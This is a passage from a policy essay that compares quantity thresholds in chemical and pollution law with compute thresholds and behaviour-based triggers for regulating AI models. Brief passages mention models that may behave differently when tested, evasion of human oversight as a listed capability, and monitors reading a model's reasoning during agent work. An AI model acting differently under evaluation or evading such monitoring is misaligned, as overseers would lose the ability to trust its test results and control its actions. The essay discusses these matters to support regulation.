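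Area sources can also face lighter duties. Major sources must generally match the emission cuts that the best-performing plants achieve. For area sources, EPA may instead require "generally available" methods, such as better equipment maintenance or covering tanks of solvent. This flexibility matters because a dry cleaner could go bankrupt trying to meet a rule that makes sense for a refinery.

Congress intended EPA to finish the area-source standards by November 2000. Environmental groups sued over the delay, and a federal court imposed a timetable. EPA announced only in 2011 that it had met the 90% requirement, after listing about 70 categories. To calculate the 90% share, EPA also needed emissions inventories. These rely heavily on estimates, such as an average emission per gallon of solvent, so the true share could be higher or lower.

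### Adding up fractions under Seveso III

The EU's Seveso III Directive of 2012 aims to prevent major industrial accidents. It is named after an Italian town where a chemical plant explosion released a cloud containing dioxin in 1976. Its thresholds are based on how much of a substance is on a site at one time, which is a reasonable guide to how bad an accident could be. More hazardous substances have lower thresholds, so a site reaches the strictest tier with 25,000 tonnes of petroleum products or with 1 kilogram of dioxins.

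Many sites store several dangerous substances, each below its own threshold. The directive handles this by dividing each quantity by its threshold and adding the results:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the amount of a substance on the site and Q is its threshold. If the sum reaches 1, the site is covered. Each substance has a threshold for the lower tier and usually a higher one for the upper tier, so the operator does the calculation twice. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary site with three substances that are toxic when inhaled.

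| Substance | On site | Lower-tier threshold | Fraction | Upper-tier threshold | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 6 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 0.60 | 25 tonnes | 0.24 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 15 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 0.30 | 200 tonnes | 0.075 |
| Another toxic liquid (category H2) | 10 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 0.20 | 200 tonnes | 0.05 |
| Total | 31 tonnes | | 1.10 | | 0.365 |

None of the three reaches its own threshold, but the first sum is above 1, so the site belongs to the lower tier. Its operator must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. The second sum is well below 1, so the operator avoids the upper tier's extra duties, such as a full safety report and an internal emergency plan.

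A tonne of chlorine is more dangerous than a tonne of ammonia, so the directive divides each amount by the substance's threshold before adding them, which puts them on a common scale of danger. For dioxins, it also weights each compound by its toxicity relative to the most toxic one before adding them up.

The rule still has gaps. Operators calculate separate sums for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards. A site with a sum of 0.9 for each would not be covered, even though one fire could cause all three kinds of harm. The sums also count only the substances on a single site, although a separate provision requires authorities to identify neighbouring sites where an accident at one could set off an accident at another.

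### Staying just below the line

A threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it, which can help the public but doesn't always. A plant near the Clean Air Act's 10-ton threshold can install filters and accept an enforceable limit on its emissions, which makes the air cleaner. Regulators call such plants "synthetic minor" sources. But a plant that emitted 4 tons under the strict rules could switch to the lighter rules and let its emissions rise to 9 tons.

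For years, EPA prevented this with its "once in, always in" policy, under which a plant that was a major source when it first had to comply with a standard kept that status permanently. EPA withdrew the policy in 2018 and wrote the change into a rule in 2020. In 2024 it restored part of the restriction for certain persistent pollutants, but Congress overturned that in 2025.

Thresholds can also make pollution appear to fall more than it has. Using data from Massachusetts, Lori Bennear (2008) estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* that as much as 40% of the observed decline in toxic releases reported under right-to-know programmes such as the TRI could be due to reporting thresholds. Suppose a facility uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 2,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 1,900. Its releases have fallen by 5%, but it no longer has to report them, so in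 the public figures they may seem to have fallen by 100%.

That estimate does not separate facilities that aimed for the threshold from those that fell below it for ordinary business reasons. The evidence of avoidance is more direct in farming. In *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011), Stacy Sneeringer and Nigel Key found evidence that some US pig farms stayed smaller to avoid the stricter water pollution rules that apply once a farm has 2,500 pigs weighing at least 55 pounds (25 kg) each.

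Companies may also try to move down a band after a regulator starts examining them. According to APA Engineering, a services company, REACH registrants that lower their tonnage after receiving a draft decision from ECHA must prove how much they made or imported in the previous year.

AI developers could probably stay just below a compute threshold with little loss of performance. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ could cut it by a fifth, to 9.6 × 10²⁵. Under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use, this would raise the model's avoidable loss by only about 3.5%. A developer well above the threshold would have to give up much more. A cluster of models just under 10²⁶ would therefore be a warning sign that developers were avoiding the rules, although efficient training could explain part of the cluster.

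### The repairs and what AI would need

Chemical and pollution laws correct quantity thresholds in four main ways. An AI version of each would need information that regulators mostly lack.

| Repair | Where it exists | What an AI counterpart would need |
|---|---|---|
| Lower thresholds for listed hazards | TRI's limits for mercury, dioxins and PFAS; the loss of TSCA's low-volume exemption | A list of hazardous kinds of model, defined clearly enough that developers know whether theirs is on it |
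| Overrides regardless of quantity | REACH authorisation and restriction; EPA's power to name single facilities | Legal power to designate a model, and tests of models below the threshold |
| Aggregation | Seveso's sum of fractions; common control under the Clean Air Act; TRI's chemical categories | A common unit for adding risks, and rules on which models belong together |
| Coverage by share of total harm | The Clean Air Act's 90% rule for area sources | An inventory of harm by kind of model, including how much people use each kind |

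Lower thresholds are probably the easiest to copy, and President Biden's executive order set one for biological models. Listing hazardous models would be harder than listing hazardous chemicals, because a model has no stable identity. A developer can fine-tune a harmless general model into a hazardous specialised one within hours, so the list would have to cover modified versions and regulators would have to update it often.

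The European Commission can override the EU's compute threshold by designating a model below 10²⁵ FLOP. Experience with low-tonnage chemicals under REACH suggests that such a power is of limited use if nobody tests the models it is meant for. A regulator could run its own tests on a sample of widely used small models. It could also require developers to hand over relevant data they already have, as REACH requires of chemical companies. Many developers already test their models for dangerous behaviour, so this would cost them much less than new tests.

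Aggregation is harder because total training compute is a poor measure of combined danger. A hundred models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP each do not have the abilities of one trained with 10²⁶. For everyday harm, a regulator would do better to add up use, for example across all the public variants a company derives from one model. For catastrophic harm, Seveso's provision on neighbouring sites is the more useful parallel, since a general model and a biological design tool may be dangerous mainly in combination.

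In principle, the 90% rule fits small models best, because it doesn't require any one of them to be very dangerous. In the invented example, models A and B fall below every current threshold and cause $10 million and $40 million of everyday harm a year. Covering only B would reach 80% of that total, so a 90% rule would require the regulator to cover A as well. With thousands of real models, the regulator could group them by use, such as companion chatbots, voice cloning or image generation, and start with the group that does the most harm.

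EPA could estimate a dry cleaner's emissions from how much solvent the cleaner bought. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate the harm from a model that people download and run at home. Even for hosted models, companies rarely publish detailed figures on use and misuse. Without that information, regulators can't tell whether they have covered 90% of the harm from small models or 20%.

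## The dispute over low-dose effects of chemicals

Tonnage bands and their overrides are stricter for some substances than others, but they are all based on the assumption that more of a substance is at least as harmful as less of it. Some toxicologists have argued for decades that this is wrong for chemicals that interfere with hormones. They think such a chemical can have a non-monotonic dose response, in which a low dose has an effect that a higher dose lacks. Regulators have had to decide what evidence would prove this claim, which resembles the idea that mid-size AI models could be riskier than the largest ones.

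### How toxicologists set a safe dose

In a standard toxicity study, researchers give groups of animals different doses, the highest of which should be large enough to cause visible harm. The highest dose that causes no visible harm is the "no observed adverse effect level", or no-effect dose. Regulators divide it by a safety factor, usually 100, which is a factor of 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals, multiplied by another 10 in case some people are more sensitive than others. The result is the tolerable daily intake (TDI), the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk.

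Regulators increasingly use a benchmark dose instead of the no-effect dose. They fit a curve to the results at all doses, estimate the dose that would cause a chosen small effect, and take the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval.

The table compares two invented chemicals. The percentages are the shares of rats that develop a defect.

| Daily dose per kg of body weight | Chemical A, monotonic | Chemical B, non-monotonic | Tested in the standard study? |
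|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | Yes |
| 0.01 mg | 2% | 6% | No |
| 0.1 mg | 2% | 20% | No |
| 1 mg | 2% | 6% | No |
| 10 mg | 2% | 2% | Yes |
| 100 mg | 12% | 12% | Yes |
| 1,000 mg | 40% | 40% | Yes |

The standard study gives the same results for both chemicals. The no-effect dose is 10 mg, and dividing it by 100 gives a TDI of 0.1 mg. That is safe for chemical A, but for chemical B it is the most harmful of the low doses. It harmed a fifth of the rats given chemical B, whereas 10 mg had no effect.

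Adding lower doses to the study might not be enough to find the problem. With 20 rats in each group, a rate of 20% means four affected rats, which is not a statistically significant difference from none in the control group by the usual standard (p ≈ 0.11). With 50 rats in each group, the researchers could expect ten affected rats against one in the control group, which is significant.

Something like this happened with DEHP, a chemical that softens plastics. *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* describes an experiment in which a high dose raised the activity of aromatase, an enzyme that makes oestrogen, in the brains of newborn male rats. A dose 100 times lower seemed to have no effect. But the researchers also tested much smaller doses, and aromatase activity fell significantly at a dose 37 times lower than the apparent no-effect dose. Dividing the apparent no-effect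 dose by a safety factor of 100 would still have set the limit below the dose that reduced activity, but by a factor of less than 3.

### How a hormone-like chemical could produce such a curve

Hormones work by binding to receptors, proteins in or on cells that trigger a response. Once a hormone or a chemical that imitates it has occupied nearly all the receptors, a higher dose adds little to the effect. This saturation makes the dose-response curve level off, but a different mechanism is needed to make it reverse direction.

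*Input for the REACH-review in 2013 on endocrine disrupters* (Hass, Christiansen and colleagues, 2013), a report for the Danish environment agency, describes several possible reasons why a chemical's effect might not rise steadily with dose. In down-regulation, cells exposed to a lot of a hormone break down receptors faster than they replace them, so the response weakens. A chemical can also compete with the body's own hormone. At low doses it fills spare receptors and adds to the response, but at high doses it can displace the natural hormone. The body may also react to a rising hormone level by producing less of the hormone itself, but this feedback does not work until about the middle of pregnancy, so it cannot explain effects on a younger fetus.

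The simplest explanation is that a chemical has two opposing effects that begin at different doses. Suppose one effect increases the weight of an organ and the other reduces it, and that each levels off as its receptors fill:

Net effect = 10 × d / (d + 1) − 12 × d / (d + 100)

Here d is the dose. Both terms always increase with dose, but the net effect rises and then falls. It is 4.9 at a dose of 1, where the second term is still small, and peaks at about 8 near a dose of 9. It then drops to 3.9 at a dose of 100 and −0.9 at 1,000.

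Medicine has real examples of effects that do not rise steadily with dose. Tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, slows the growth of tumours that depend on oestrogen. But in some patients a lower range of doses stimulates the cancer, and symptoms can briefly get worse at the start of treatment. Nutrients have a U-shaped curve, since too little or too much of a vitamin can cause illness, so regulators set a range instead of a single limit.

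### The dispute from 2012 to 2021

The modern dispute developed around a long review by Vandenberg and colleagues (2012), *Hormones and endocrine-disrupting chemicals*. They collected hundreds of examples of non-monotonic responses from cells, animals and human populations, and called such responses "remarkably common" among natural hormones and the chemicals that disrupt them. They concluded that when the curve is non-monotonic, high-dose tests cannot predict the effects of low doses, and that safety testing needs fundamental changes.

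Hass and colleagues checked many of the review's examples. They thought its definition of a non-monotonic response, a curve whose slope changes sign anywhere in the tested range, was too broad. In cell experiments, a response can rise and then fall because high doses kill the cells. They attributed the results of almost half of the review's 80 cell experiments to this and found clear evidence of a non-monotonic response in only 16%.

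Animal studies provided stronger evidence. Hass and colleagues examined 34 and judged that 5 gave clear evidence, 22 gave some and 7 gave little or none. In one of the clear cases, researchers exposed mice in the womb to diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen. Doses of 0.02 to 2 micrograms (µg) per kilogram increased the weight of the prostate in adulthood, while 200 µg per kilogram reduced it.

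The EPA reached a more conservative conclusion in a 2013 draft review. It accepted that hormone-disrupting chemicals can have non-monotonic responses, but found them mostly in cell experiments, at high doses and after short exposures. It found too little evidence that harmful non-monotonic responses occur below the no-effect doses from standard tests. Boulder Weekly's *Critics* reports that the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, took this as confirmation that the evidence for harm was "at best, very weak". Vandenberg welcomed the admission that such responses exist but criticised other parts of the draft.

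EPA asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to check the draft. The council's *Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's State-of-the-Science Evaluation* (2014) found that separate groups had written the sections on oestrogens, androgens and thyroid hormones without a common plan. EPA had clearly explained how it chose studies only in the part on thyroid hormones in mammals, and it had left out studies of people. The council could not tell whether the evidence supported EPA's confidence in its existing tests, because the draft did not analyse how well those tests would detect a non-monotonic curve. This was a serious criticism of EPA's reasoning, but it did not show that EPA's conclusion was wrong.

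The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had commissioned a more systematic review, described in *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2021). The reviewers searched for studies with signs of a non-monotonic response and at least five dose groups, then applied six checks to each set of results. Among other things, they checked whether chance or a single unusual dose group could explain the pattern, whether the effect in one direction was smaller than 5%, and whether the curve was implausibly steep. Only 10 of the 179 sets of animal results passed all six checks, and another 36 passed five. In most of the others, a single unusual dose group was the likely explanation.

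Some cases were well supported. Caffeine makes mice more active at moderate doses and less active at very high ones. Tropane alkaloids, natural toxins that can contaminate food crops, slow the heart at low doses and speed it up at higher ones. More and colleagues found a biologically plausible non-monotonic effect of DEHP on testosterone after birth, but "no clear indications" of one for bisphenol A, the chemical at the centre of the dispute.

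These results show that many published claims of non-monotonic responses were weak. The other curves may still have been non-monotonic, since many of the studies were too small to establish any shape. For that reason, the National Research Council had warned against making statistical significance an absolute requirement.

### The CLARITY study and its conflicting readings

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used to make polycarbonate plastic and the resins that line food cans. It weakly mimics oestrogen, and most people consume small amounts of it. In 2012 US agencies launched CLARITY-BPA, a project to settle whether low doses do harm. The project cost $30 million, according to EHN, an environmental health news site.

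The core study followed official testing guidelines. Researchers at a US Food and Drug Administration laboratory gave rats daily doses of 2.5, 25, 250, 2,500 or 25,000 µg of BPA per kilogram of body weight. Two other groups received a synthetic oestrogen, to check that the rats would respond to oestrogen, and a control group received neither. Dosing began in the womb. Some rats received BPA only until they were weaned at 21 days, others for life, and the researchers examined them after one or two years. Fourteen university teams, who did not know the doses, then studied animals and tissues from the same project for effects that guideline studies don't normally measure.

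The core study concluded that some changes at 25,000 µg might be due to BPA. At lower doses, the differences from the control group did not grow with dose, sometimes appeared at only one dose, and were not consistent across organs or ages. The higher dose of synthetic oestrogen had clear effects, so the rats could respond to oestrogen.

The best argument for this reading is that large studies produce many false alarms. If researchers compare five dose groups with a control group on 100 measures, and BPA does nothing, about 25 of the 500 comparisons will still be significant at the 5% level by chance, often as isolated effects at one dose.

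The best reply is that a non-monotonic effect would also not grow steadily with dose, so scientists who dismiss a result for that reason alone have assumed that such effects do not occur. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, a defence of stricter limits, points out that the lowest dose affected the brain, prostate, urinary tract, ovary, mammary gland and heart in different parts of the project.

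One result shows how hard it is to choose between the two readings. After two years of dosing with BPA, overgrowth of the vaginal lining was significantly more common at 25, 2,500 and 25,000 µg, but not at 250. In *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*, Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer (2025) treat the lack of a significant increase at 250 µg as a sign that BPA was not responsible. They conclude that even 25,000 µg did no harm. Sondenheimer works for Covestro, a plastics manufacturer, and Badding and Aly work for Exponent, a consulting firm.

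More and colleagues also checked a university team's claim that newborn rats' weight rose and then fell as the dose increased. Two versions of the same statistical method gave probabilities of 59% and 46% that the curve was non-monotonic, so the claim had roughly even odds of being right.

The project made all its data public but did not end the dispute. NIEHS (2021), the US environmental health institute that helped run the project, acknowledged that the core study's authors and the university researchers had not agreed.

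### Bisphenol A: the new limit and the ban

EFSA nevertheless cut its limit for BPA twice. The table lists its main decisions and the alternative that the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) proposed. A nanogram (ng) is a thousandth of a microgram.

| Decision | Daily limit per kg of body weight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2006 | 50 µg | No effect at 5,000 µg in rodents, divided by 100 |
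| EFSA, 2015 (temporary) | 4 µg | Changes in kidney weight in mice |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 ng | An increase in certain immune cells in mice |
| BfR's alternative | 200 ng | A different effect and a different conversion from mice to people |

The 2023 limit for BPA is 20,000 times lower than the one before it. Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, based it on the share of Th17 cells, immune cells involved in inflammation, in young mice whose mothers had received BPA. They calculated a benchmark dose and converted it to a human equivalent of 8.2 ng per kilogram a day. They divided this by 50, the product of three factors: 2.5 in case people are more sensitive than mice, 10 for differences between people, and 2 because other effects might begin at even lower doses. That gives 0.16 ng, which rounds to 0.2 ng. Average intake in every age group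 was at least hundreds of times the new limit, so the panel concluded that BPA in food was a health concern for everyone.

Other agencies objected strongly. The European Medicines Agency (EMA 2023) accepted that Th17 cells had increased but saw no proof that this made mice or people ill. It wanted direct evidence that such an intermediate effect causes disease. EFSA replied that Th17 cells play a part in diseases such as psoriasis and some kinds of asthma, and that regulators can weigh all the evidence for a link even if no single study demonstrates the whole link.

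BfR also criticised the mouse study, raising strong objections to a figure as precise as 0.2 ng. The animals lived in polycarbonate cages, which can release BPA, and nobody had tested their feed for it, so their true dose was unknown. The conversion to a human dose relied on blood measurements from one or two mice at a time over a single hour. BfR thinks this choice alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low.

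BfR's other main argument depends on how harm changes with dose. It cites a study from the CLARITY project that made more than 530 immune measurements in rats and found no harm at doses up to 25,000 µg. But CLARITY did not measure Th17 cells, and its lowest dose was equivalent to about 414 ng in people by Lambré and colleagues' conversion, or 50 times the 8.2 ng they started from. The lack of harm at much higher doses is still good evidence that tiny doses are safe, at least in rats, if harm rises with dose, but it is much weaker evidence if harm peaks at low doses.

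EFSA did not make that argument, and evidence of non-monotonic curves played almost no part in setting the limit. The panel looked for such curves and examined one CLARITY result on mammary glands in detail, but did not accept it. It derived the TDI with the ordinary benchmark method, which More and colleagues say to use with caution when a curve is non-monotonic. The limit changed because researchers had tested much lower doses and measured effects that earlier studies had ignored. A harmful effect at a low dose does not imply a non-monotonic curve, because the effect may get worse as the dose rises.

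In December 2024, despite the two agencies' dissent, the European Commission used EFSA's opinion to ban BPA in materials that touch food. The ban took effect in January 2025, and most products had to comply by July 2026, with longer deadlines and a few exemptions for uses that are hard to replace. Regulators in North America, Australia and Asia still consider current dietary exposure safe, according to Badding and colleagues.

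### Identifying chemicals by how they work

The EU has another way of dealing with hormone-disrupting chemicals, which avoids the argument about curves. Since 2018 its rules for pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants and rat poison) have identified a substance as an endocrine disruptor if it meets three conditions:

- It has a harmful effect on a whole organism or its offspring.
- It alters how the hormone system works.
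- The harmful effect is a consequence of that alteration, shown by at least a biologically plausible link.

None of the conditions requires regulators to find a safe dose or establish the shape of the dose-response curve. A harmful effect at a high dose can count if it comes from disruption of the hormone system and is not a side effect of general poisoning. In 2023 the EU added endocrine disruption to its general system for classifying chemicals, with one category for known or presumed disruptors and another for suspected ones.

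REACH allows officials to list endocrine disruptors as substances of very high concern, and they listed BPA on this ground in 2017. The consequences of listing depend partly on whether officials can determine a safe dose. If they can, a company can get permission to use the substance by showing that exposure stays below that dose. If they cannot, the company must show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that there is no suitable substitute.

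Hass and colleagues argue that it is more reasonable to assume that no dose is safe during early development. A fetus already has active hormones and cannot yet regulate them well, so even a small addition could have an effect. They also point out that no experiment can prove or disprove that a threshold exists, because every method misses effects below a certain size.

The main weakness of identifying endocrine disruptors by mode of action is that it ignores potency. A chemical that disrupts hormones only at enormous doses can get the same label as one that does so at trace doses. Regulators therefore have to consider exposure later. EU law, for example, generally bars endocrine disruptors from pesticides but allows exceptions where people's exposure is negligible.

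### The standard of proof and its price

Regulators and their advisers never agreed on a single test for a non-monotonic curve, but their requirements overlap.

| Requirement | One version of it | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Enough doses | Five dose groups in the review for EFSA; three plus a control in the BPA assessment | Drawing a peak through too few points |
| Agreement between doses | Two neighbouring doses with an effect in the same direction, at least one of them significant (Lambré and colleagues) | Relying on one unusual group |
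| A test of the turn itself | Significant slopes on both sides of the peak (Hass and colleagues) | Treating a difference from the control group as a reversal |
| Replication | The same effect at the same doses in another study, unless it is biologically plausible (Lambré and colleagues) | Accepting a chance result |
| A mechanism | An explanation through the hormone system (Hass and colleagues) | Mistaking general poisoning for a hormonal effect |
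| Relevance to health | A link from the measured change to actual harm (More and colleagues) | Regulating a harmless change |

These requirements are sensible, but ordinary safety studies rarely meet them because they use few doses and small groups. A regulator who demands this much proof without paying for suitable studies will almost never find a non-monotonic curve. Zoeller and Vandenberg (2015), in *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)*, also object to the usual assumption that doses below the lowest one with an observed effect are harmless, since a study may be unable to detect harm at those doses.

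The AI results with a turning point would mostly fail these tests too. The strongest are the peaks in errors that Wei and colleagues found in mid-size models. These peaks have a possible mechanism, but they come from a single family of models and have no established link to harm.

The harm done by waiting to ban BPA depends on whether EFSA or BfR is right about the safe intake. If EFSA's 2023 limit is correct, nearly everyone in Europe was taking in more than a safe amount in 2015, when EFSA found no health concern from food. The EU restricted BPA in baby bottles in 2011 without waiting for full proof, but the general ban came 13 years after Vandenberg's review. If BfR is right, much of the population was already near or below a safe level, and manufacturers have had to replace a useful material for little benefit, perhaps with substitutes that scientists have studied less.

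EFSA eventually acted without settling the shape of the dose-response curve. An AI regulator could do the same by testing small and mid-size models directly. If a model with 8 billion parameters causes serious harm, the regulator has a reason to act whether or not a larger model causes more.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Training compute differs from a dose because it describes how a developer made a product, while a dose is the amount of a substance that reaches one person. Someone who uses a small model does not receive a small amount of a large one. The closest thing to a dose in AI is exposure, such as the hours a teenager spends with a companion chatbot. Two models trained with the same compute can also behave very differently because of their data and safety training, whereas two batches of pure BPA are chemically identical.

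The idea of two opposing effects applies better to AI, since models might learn to carry out harmful requests at a smaller scale than they learn to refuse them. But developers decide how much safety training a model gets, and nothing comparable to a receptor ensures that larger models will learn to refuse harmful requests.

AI models also change much faster than chemicals. BPA was the same molecule when EFSA assessed it in 2006 and in 2023, so research on it could accumulate for 17 years. A developer can replace a model within months or change its behaviour under the same name, as OpenAI has done with GPT-4o. A two-year study like CLARITY would mostly describe models people had stopped using.

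Experiments on AI, however, are much cheaper and faster. Researchers can give identical prompts to every size of model in a family, repeat the test thousands of times, and have another team check the result within days. They could therefore meet the requirements to test enough sizes and replicate results far more easily than toxicologists can meet the same requirements for doses. It would still take a long time to show that a difference in test answers leads to harm in the world.

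Finally, people who misuse AI respond to the rules. A rule that makes large models harder to misuse can send people to smaller ones, whereas a ban on BPA does not change how toxic it is. Suppose 1,000 scammers use a large model, a new law forces its developer to block them, and 800 switch to a small open-weight model. Harm from the small model rises even though the model has not changed, so a curve measured before the law would no longer be accurate.

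## Triggers based on what a model does

A behaviour-based trigger is a rule that applies to a model because of what it does in tests or in use, whatever its training compute. Legislators can write one without settling how risk changes with model size, but it takes much more work to write than a compute threshold.

### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts. The table shows them for a hypothetical rule on companion chatbots, many of which probably run on models below every current compute threshold.

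| Part | What it settles | Invented rule for companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the model must not do | Encourage self-harm in a user who has mentioned it |
| Test or event | How the behaviour comes to light | 30,000 simulated conversations before release; confirmed complaints afterwards |
| Level | How much is too much | One failure in the test, or 20 confirmed complaints in a month |
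| Measurer | Who runs the test and counts the complaints | A tester whom the regulator chooses and the developer pays |
| Duty | What the developer must then do | Keep out users under 18, fix the fault and report to the regulator monthly |
| Exit | How the model leaves the tier | The corrected version passes a new test, and complaints stay below 5 a month for six months |

Regulation that restricts models based on what they do also needs a rule for lifting the restrictions, which is easy to forget. Without one, developers get no legal benefit from fixing a fault, and the regulator's list of restricted models only grows. If the rule is too lenient, a developer can make small changes and repeat the test until the model passes by luck.

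The rule also needs a scope, so that providers know whether the test applies to them. It would cover any service offered to the public as a companion. The regulator would not need to know the model's training compute, but would have to decide how to treat a general-purpose assistant that lonely people use as a companion.

### What a model can do, tends to do and has done

A trigger can depend on a model's abilities, its tendencies or its record. A capability trigger applies once tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing when a skilled person tries to make it, and a few clear successes are enough to show this. A tendency trigger depends on how often the model does something harmful in ordinary use, which must be measured as a rate. An incident trigger depends on events that have already happened.

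The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) treats abilities and tendencies as separate sources of risk. The abilities include hacking, helping with weapons, manipulating people and evading human oversight. The tendencies, which it calls propensities, include making up information, discriminating, and acting without reasonable regard for the law. It also lists circumstances such as the number of users, the tools a model can use and how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

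Because abilities mostly rise with scale, a compute threshold is a tolerable substitute for a capability trigger, at least until training takes less compute. Tendencies have no consistent relationship with size, so a compute threshold cannot replace a tendency trigger.

Capability tests are also of little use for many everyday harms. Nearly any language model can produce bad medical advice if someone asks for it, so the harm to the public depends on how often a model gives bad advice in response to sincere questions, such as those from a worried parent.

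### A capability trigger at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, contain a capability trigger that the company applied in August 2026. The rules set two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

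On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Earlier models had reached only the High level.

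OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do either. It had concluded the night before, from a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. This standard puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe, which suits a severe hazard because waiting for proof of danger might have meant waiting for a successful attack.

In response, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, restricted its access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet the new requirements. Automated monitors began checking the model's written reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including in training, so that staff could interrupt risky activity. The monitoring added about 20% to compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On September 1, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit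 access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that a broad release was coming soon, but that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full capabilities.

This trigger has a defined behaviour, a level and real duties, and it works without a compute threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with the law, notes that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. The trigger is weaker on measurement, because OpenAI ran the deciding tests itself, although it promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations. It is also weaker on exit, because the announcement sets no condition for leaving the Critical level, except that further tests might rule that level out.

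A company can also rewrite a voluntary trigger. OpenAI was already revising its framework eleven days after the announcement. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, but it replaced that approach in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes no unilateral promise to meet the second standard. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That worry is reasonable for one company, and it is also a good argument for putting the trigger in a law that binds its rivals too.

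### Tiers in the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice turns the same idea into a procedure that regulators can check. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Those who sign must address at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

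For each of these, the developer defines tiers of risk in advance and describes the safeguards each tier will require. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's abilities, though the developer may add its tendencies or other measures. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached. If tests show that a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again before going ahead.

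Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET points out that they must at least decide this in advance, which stops them from relaxing the standard just before a release. Two companies could still set different tiers for the same ability, so an identical model might need strong safeguards at one and none at the other.

The code sets a clear end point for one requirement, protection against theft. A model no longer needs this protection once it is less capable than some model that anyone can download, because a thief would then gain little by stealing it.

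This helps very little with small models, because the code covers only models with systemic risk. The tiers don't apply to a chatbot trained with 10²⁴ FLOP unless the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the code would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code's safety rules, they urged the Commission to explore thresholds based on factors other than compute, including capabilities.

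Critics of capability triggers say that tests understate what a model can do. A tester who tries for two weeks may miss something that thousands of users discover in a month, and better software tools can make the same model more capable a year later. To address this, the code requires testers to work at least as hard as the attackers they are worried about. Testers may need to fine-tune the model, give it tools and let it use more compute per answer, and they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.

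Developers must also add a safety margin for whatever the tests missed. Suppose a tier begins when a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and past models have gained up to 15 percentage points in the year after testing. The developer should act when a model completes 35% of them.

This reply is adequate for a hosted model, because the developer can repeat the tests and add safeguards as the model improves. The code requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. The objection still holds for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot add safeguards to copies that other people have improved. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, so good test results always need to be checked against how the model behaves in use.

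Another objection is that developers cannot know their duties before training, whereas they can calculate training compute in advance. The code reduces this problem by requiring developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They must also run lighter tests at points fixed beforehand, such as whenever training compute passes a certain amount, so they should know when a model is nearing a tier.

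This objection is weak for small models, because a developer planning an 8-billion-parameter model can test existing models of that size and get a fair idea of what to expect. For frontier models, it is partly valid. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, so its recommendations rely on developers making a strong argument for safety. OpenAI had to pause some of its work on Astra after a few days of results. The companies affected can cope with that uncertainty, but it is a real drawback that a compute threshold would have avoided.

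### Who does the testing

Developers run most of these tests on their own models and have a reason to want reassuring results, so the EU code also requires outside evaluators. A developer can do without them only if its model is similar to or safer than one that has already passed, or if it finds nobody qualified through an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days.

Outside testing can be expensive, and testers can lose independence if the company they are testing covers the cost. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. It used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article that Sen. Jerry McNerney's office reposted. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. An investigator should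 not have to depend on free access from the company it is investigating, although none of this shows that METR's findings were wrong.

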